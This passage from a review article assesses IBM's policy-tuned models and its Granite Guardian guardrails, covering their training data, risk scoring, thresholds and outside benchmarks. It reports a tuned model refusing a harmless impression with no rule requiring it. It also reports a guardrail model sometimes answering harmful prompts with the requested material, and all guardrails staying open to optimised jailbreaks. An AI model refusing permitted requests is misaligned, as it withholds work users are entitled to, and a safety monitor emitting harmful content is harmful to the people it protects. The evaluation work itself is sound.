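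Most importantly, Padhi and colleagues do not report a win rate for the original Mistral model with RAG, which many deployers would try first because it requires no training. Without that comparison, nobody can tell from the experiment whether the tuning was worth the effort.

Some of the sample answers also suggest a side effect. When a prompt asked for an impression of Donald Trump, the original model gave one, but the version tuned on the human rights declaration replied that it could not do impressions, although the declaration does not forbid them. Padhi and colleagues present the samples as evidence of better responses, but a red-teamer might reasonably count this refusal as damage to the model.

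### Tuning or putting the rules in the prompt

Deployers now have the simpler option of putting the whole policy document in the prompt. The Business Conduct Guidelines come to roughly 15,000 tokens, which current models can fit in the prompt. This removes the risk of retrieving the wrong passage. When a gift limit changes, the company only has to edit the document, while a tuned model may keep giving the old limit until someone retrains it. The approach also works with closed models that deployers cannot tune freely.

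In 2023, Varshney objected that prompting is not always reliable and that it uses extra tokens with every request. The extra tokens still matter to a company that handles millions of requests with a small model, or whose rules run to thousands of pages. The models' reliability has changed a great deal since then, so old comparisons are a poor guide.

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) tried both approaches in *ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tuned small open models on 897 synthetic examples based on news articles, the broadcaster's AI principles and staff-reviewed answers. After preference optimisation, the models improved on tests of science reasoning, social bias and truthfulness. The researchers also put the principles into the prompt of GPT-4-turbo. Its score on the bias test rose by about 78% compared with a generic prompt, but none of the custom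 prompts improved its truthfulness score, and the worst lowered it by almost 6%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, and GPT-4-turbo is now an old model. The researchers used general benchmarks as proxies for the broadcaster's principles, so they did not measure whether a model followed an ABC rule in a particular case.

Other evidence suggests that supplying rules when a model writes can work well. In *Standardize*, Imperial, Forey and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) guided generation with material extracted from expert standards. They report gains of 45% to 100% in precise accuracy across open and commercial models.

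For a company with one rulebook of moderate length and access to a strong model, putting the rules in the prompt is probably the right first step. Tuning would then be justified only if it gave better results. A fair test would compare a current model that has the full guidelines in its prompt with a tuned one, using questions from real employees and having compliance officers grade the answers. With either approach, the company can add a guardrail model that checks answers against a criterion the company has written itself.

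### Uptake and similar work

There is little public evidence that anyone outside IBM uses Alignment Studio. IBM Research's web page for the paper by Achintalwar and colleagues gives the abstract but lists no code or product, and the closest follow-up, by Padhi and colleagues, came from the same group. By contrast, deployers can download the Atlas and Granite Guardian.

Other organisations have had similar ideas, however. Akatsuka et al. (2024), in *Rule-Guided Language Model Alignment for Text Generation Management in Industrial Use Cases*, worked on getting a car-repair recommendation model to follow safety rules. They report better results than from applying rules chosen by a simplified method, so choosing the right rules for a case may matter as much as having them. *How to train an LLM to follow a code of conduct*, on the website of the OECD's AI policy observatory, describes a framework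 for models used in business that breaks the OECD's five AI principles into explicit instructions. Framers similarly divides IBM's guidelines into individual policies, although IBM's document contains far more specific rules.

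## Checking prompts and answers with Granite Guardian

Tuning can make bad answers rarer but cannot eliminate them, and it does not stop employees from typing in things they shouldn't. Granite Guardian is IBM's family of guardrail models for checking both prompts and answers. Each model reads text along with the definition of one risk, then answers yes or no to whether that risk is present. IBM drew on the AI Risk Atlas for its list of risks, and deployers can also write their own definitions.

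### A separate detector for each risk

IBM Research began with small models that each detected one problem. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes ten of these detectors, which cover problems such as explicit hate speech, subtler hatred, stigma, and answers that depart from their source. Each had roughly 30 million parameters, and many could run without a graphics processor. IBM used the explicit-hate detector to remove hateful text from the training data for its Granite language models.

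The researchers tried several detectors in an internal tool with more than 25,000 users. Users found that the implicit-hate detector flagged a lot of innocent text. Detectors also did badly on long answers because most of their training examples were short. Letting the implicit-hate detector abstain when it could not rule out either label made it somewhat more accurate on the texts it still classified.

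Labelling was harder to fix. There was very little data on stigma, so the researchers had a language model write examples and people label them. One example was "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." A labeller cannot know who wrote that sentence or why, and people may reasonably disagree about how to label it. Each new risk also needed its own dataset and model. A larger language model can instead read a definition of the risk, including one that was not in its training data.

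### What Granite Guardian looks for

IBM released the first version of Granite Guardian, 3.0, in October 2024. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) explain that they made it by fine-tuning two Granite 3.0 models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. It checks for harm in general, and specifically for social bias, violence, profanity, sexual content and unethical behaviour. It also checks prompts for jailbreaking, or attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The team defines general harm as "content considered universally harmful", an odd choice given that one member, Varshney, had criticised AI companies for treating their own ethics as universal.

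Three further checks are for chatbots that use RAG:

- **Context relevance:** the application has fetched a passage that does not help with the question, such as the travel policy when an employee asked about gifts.
- **Groundedness:** the answer makes a claim that the passage contradicts or does not support, such as the wrong gift limit.
- **Answer relevance:** the answer does not address the question.

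An answer can pass all three and still be wrong, for example if it faithfully quotes an outdated gift limit.

### The training data

Padhi and colleagues took 7,000 opening prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic about harmless behaviour, and had one of three language models answer each prompt. Three people independently labelled each prompt and each answer as safe or unsafe and chose categories of harm. The researchers then trained an early version of Granite Guardian and sent the annotators another 1,000 prompt-and-answer pairs that were especially hard for it to classify.

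All 18 annotators listed in the researchers' table are in the United States, eight of them in Florida. The researchers describe the group as diverse, but it is a narrow base for judging what is universally harmful. Agreement among the annotators was lowest for jailbreaking, at 0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for answers, compared with 0.894 and 0.883 for unethical behaviour.

Synthetic data covered cases that were rare in the human-labelled set. Language models wrote harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, and innocent questions that look dangerous, such as how to smash a ball in tennis. For the RAG checks, the researchers started with existing sets of questions, passages and correct answers. A language model then wrote an answer that contradicted the passage, an answer that did not address the question, and a question the passage could not answer.

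### From yes or no to a probability

The researchers put every example into the same template, in which they tell the model that it is a safety agent, give it the text to check and then the definition of the risk, and ask whether the text is harmful by that definition. The model must answer "Yes" or "No". To check for a different risk, a deployer changes the definition.

The model also assigns a probability to every token it might have produced first, and Padhi and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate a risk score. They take the 20 likeliest tokens and add up the probabilities of all those that contain "yes", ignoring capitals and spaces. Call this total *Y*. They do the same for "no" to get *N*. Finally they take the logarithms of the two totals and apply softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. This simplifies to an ordinary fraction:

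risk = e^(ln *Y*) / (e^(ln *Y*) + e^(ln *N*)) = *Y* / (*Y* + *N*)

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.12, "No" 0.42 and "no" 0.02. Then *Y* is 0.52 and *N* is 0.44, so the risk is 0.52 / 0.96, or about 0.54. The most likely single token is "No", so a program that reads only the model's written answer would let the text through, while one that blocks text with a risk above 0.5 would stop it. A deployer has to decide which method to use.

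The probabilities are useful for ranking texts from most to least suspicious, but a risk of 0.54 does not necessarily mean that 54% of such texts are harmful. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) decided against using these probabilities in *POLY-GUARD*, their comparison of guardrails, because they saw no clear evidence that the numbers were calibrated in this way.

### Choosing a threshold

A guardrail's recall is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also the false positive rate.

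AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Padhi and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model caught about 68% of harmful texts at a false positive rate of 10%. If employees sent a chatbot 10,000 prompts, of which 1% were harmful, the model would catch 68 of the 100 harmful prompts at that threshold. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. The table shows results for the same 10,000 prompts at this threshold and two stricter ones, using the reported recall at each.

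| False positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 6% |
| 1% | 29 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 7 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | about 40% |

Precision was 78% in the researchers' own tests, mainly because about 40% of the texts were harmful. Very few workplaces have such a high share of harmful texts in their traffic.

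The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If the application refuses to answer, 990 wrongly blocked questions would soon drive employees away. If it only saves the conversation for someone to sample once a week, the same false alarms may not matter much. A deployer could sensibly run the guardrail on a few thousand ordinary prompts from the company's own staff, set the threshold where the number of false alarms becomes tolerable, and then test known bad prompts to see how many the guardrail still catches.

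The template holds one risk definition, so checking for five risks takes five runs of the model. If each check has a 1% false positive rate and their mistakes are unrelated, the five together will flag nearly 5% of harmless prompts.

### The 2024 results

On the combined tests for harm, the 8-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.841 for the best version of Llama Guard, Meta's family of guardrail models. On groundedness it scored 0.854, second to MiniCheck's 0.873. MiniCheck only checks claims against documents, so second place was a good result for a general guardrail. Padhi and colleagues concluded that Granite Guardian was the "most generalizable and competitive model available".

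The comparison on harm does not really support that. The researchers ran Google's ShieldGemma with only its policy on dangerous content, although the tests also contained hate speech, sexual material and other kinds of harm. ShieldGemma caught less than 30% of the harmful texts, and some of the texts it missed must have been on subjects it had not been told to look for.

Some of the test data also came from HH-RLHF, a source of Granite Guardian's training data, which makes those tests a poor guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model had the highest AUC on three of the eight test sets for which Padhi and colleagues report one, and all three draw at least some of their prompts from HH-RLHF. A Llama Guard model did better on each of the other five. Other models shared Granite Guardian's advantage, as *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF in the training data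 of ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard.

Granite Guardian also loses its lead at one of the stricter thresholds, a false positive rate of 1%, where it caught 29% of harmful texts and Llama Guard 3 caught 32%. On these figures, a deployer that can tolerate few false alarms would have had no reason to prefer IBM's model.

Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested the models only in English, and that the models have little information about the circumstances in which someone wrote a text. For example, a manager who asks how to handle a harassment complaint may need to quote the abusive message. A guardrail that checks only the prompt may flag it for profanity.

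### Later versions and user-written criteria

Version 3.2, in February 2025, included a model with 5 billion parameters that IBM made by pruning a larger one, which means removing parts of the network. Version 3.3 can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. IBM's documentation shows this with a passage about an Andy Warhol film that Jonas Mekas first screened in July 1964. The answer being checked dates the screening to 24 December 1922, which is Mekas's date of birth. The model finds the relevant sentence, explains the mix-up and identifies the wrong date. The explanation is much more useful to a reviewer than a "yes" alone, though it takes longer to produce.

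IBM has also added a check for faulty function calls, one of the agentic risks in the Atlas. In the documentation's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video, and Granite Guardian flags the assistant's call because it uses the right tool but a parameter name that the tool does not recognise. IBM reports that, as of 2 October 2025, Granite Guardian had always ranked in the top three on LLM-AggreFact, a public ranking of models that check claims against documents.

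Version 3.0 already let deployers supply their own risk definitions. IBM now promotes this feature as "bring your own criteria", and version 4.1, from April 2026, also supports it. In one example, the model checks for personal information in a message that contains a US social security number. It correctly flags the message, but only after several paragraphs of reasoning, including a plan to "brainstorm new ideas". The output also includes a claim that there is no ambiguity, although the number has 11 digits and a real one has nine.

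The deployer of the employee chatbot could write a criterion to catch answers that permit forbidden gifts. The conduct guidelines are not built into the guardrail, so the deployer would also have to supply the relevant rule. IBM warns that custom criteria need testing. A compliance officer could write a few dozen acceptable and unacceptable answers for each rule and check whether the guardrail tells them apart.

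IBM recommends the main models for monitoring and spot checks, where moderate cost and delay are acceptable. For applications with tighter limits, it offers a 38-million-parameter model that detects only hate, abuse and profanity, much like one of the early detectors.

### Tests by outsiders

GuardBench combines 40 safety datasets, but it predates the current guardrails and does not measure cost or speed. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, designed *BELLS-O* to address these gaps with new test data. In its tests, Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, caught 93.1% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of harmless ones. Its detection rate was the third highest of 24 systems, behind Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose open model. Granite Guardian took about 0.19 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b.

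Granite Guardian was closer to the middle of the field at checking answers, where it caught 91.3% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its weakest category, at 75%, includes advice on taking credit for a colleague's work, a kind of misconduct an employer would want to catch.

These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, and they did not run Granite Guardian on their jailbreak tests. The false positive rate was measured on only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate for such prompts could be as high as 1.9%.

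*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used harder prompts, including many jailbreak attempts. The same version of Granite Guardian came third of ten models, with 81.0% of its verdicts correct. It caught 77% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless ones. At these rates, about 6% of its flags on the 10,000 employee prompts would be correct, compared with about 76% at the BELLS-O rates. A deployer cannot expect either figure to hold for its own staff.

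Young also wrote 145 new prompts, so that models could not have seen them in training. Accuracy fell for every model with reported results. The 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest fall, 6.5 percentage points, and Young suggests that it may therefore be a better choice where new attacks are likely. This seems wrong, because the model started at only 56.2% and its accuracy had little room to fall. On the new prompts it scored 49.7% and the larger 3.3 model scored 46.9%, a difference well within the 8.2-point margin of error. The smaller model also flagged about a third of harmless prompts across the whole test.

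Some of the new prompts are also debatable. One borderline example is basically a request for household safety advice, and Young appears to count letting it through as a mistake. The paper also has reporting errors. Its listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, and it gives both 12.5% and 51% as the share of harmful prompts that the 5-billion-parameter model missed.

More worryingly, this model sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Young reports that this happened in 11.1% of its responses, some of which contained the harmful material the user had asked for. IBM warns that the models may behave unpredictably without the prescribed template, and Young does not print the prompts used, so the set-up may be partly responsible. In a separate experiment, using seven different templates changed the accuracy of the larger 3.3 model by only 1.2 points,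 but that experiment did not include the 5-billion-parameter model. Whatever the cause, deployers can protect themselves by having their software accept only a yes or no from the guardrail and never show its text to users.

The test by Kang and colleagues is the most relevant to an employee chatbot. They collected more than 150 policy documents, including company rules on workplace conduct, and had language models write examples that broke each rule and similar ones that followed it. They scored 19 guardrails by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). One of two Granite Guardian models came first in human resources, finance, law, education and code generation. The two models have 3 billion and 5 billion parameters.

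On the rules of service and infrastructure companies, the 3-billion-parameter model caught 89% of violations and the 5-billion-parameter model caught 80%. If half of the examples were harmless, as seems to have been intended, the smaller model wrongly flagged roughly a third of the harmless ones and the larger about a tenth, judging by their F1 scores. Kang and colleagues also found that all the guardrails remained vulnerable to attacks optimised against them, so deployers should not rely on any of these models as their only protection.

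All these tests used versions up to 3.3, and the results may not carry over to 4.1.

### Uptake

Granite Guardian is available through other organisations' software as well as IBM's. Mozilla's any-guardrail, a tool that lets developers switch between guardrails, supports it, and NVIDIA includes it in its model catalogue. This makes it easy for a deployer to try Granite Guardian alongside its rivals. Researchers also compare their own systems with it. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), for example, uses version 3.0 as a baseline. However, there are no public figures on how many companies run Granite Guardian on live traffic.
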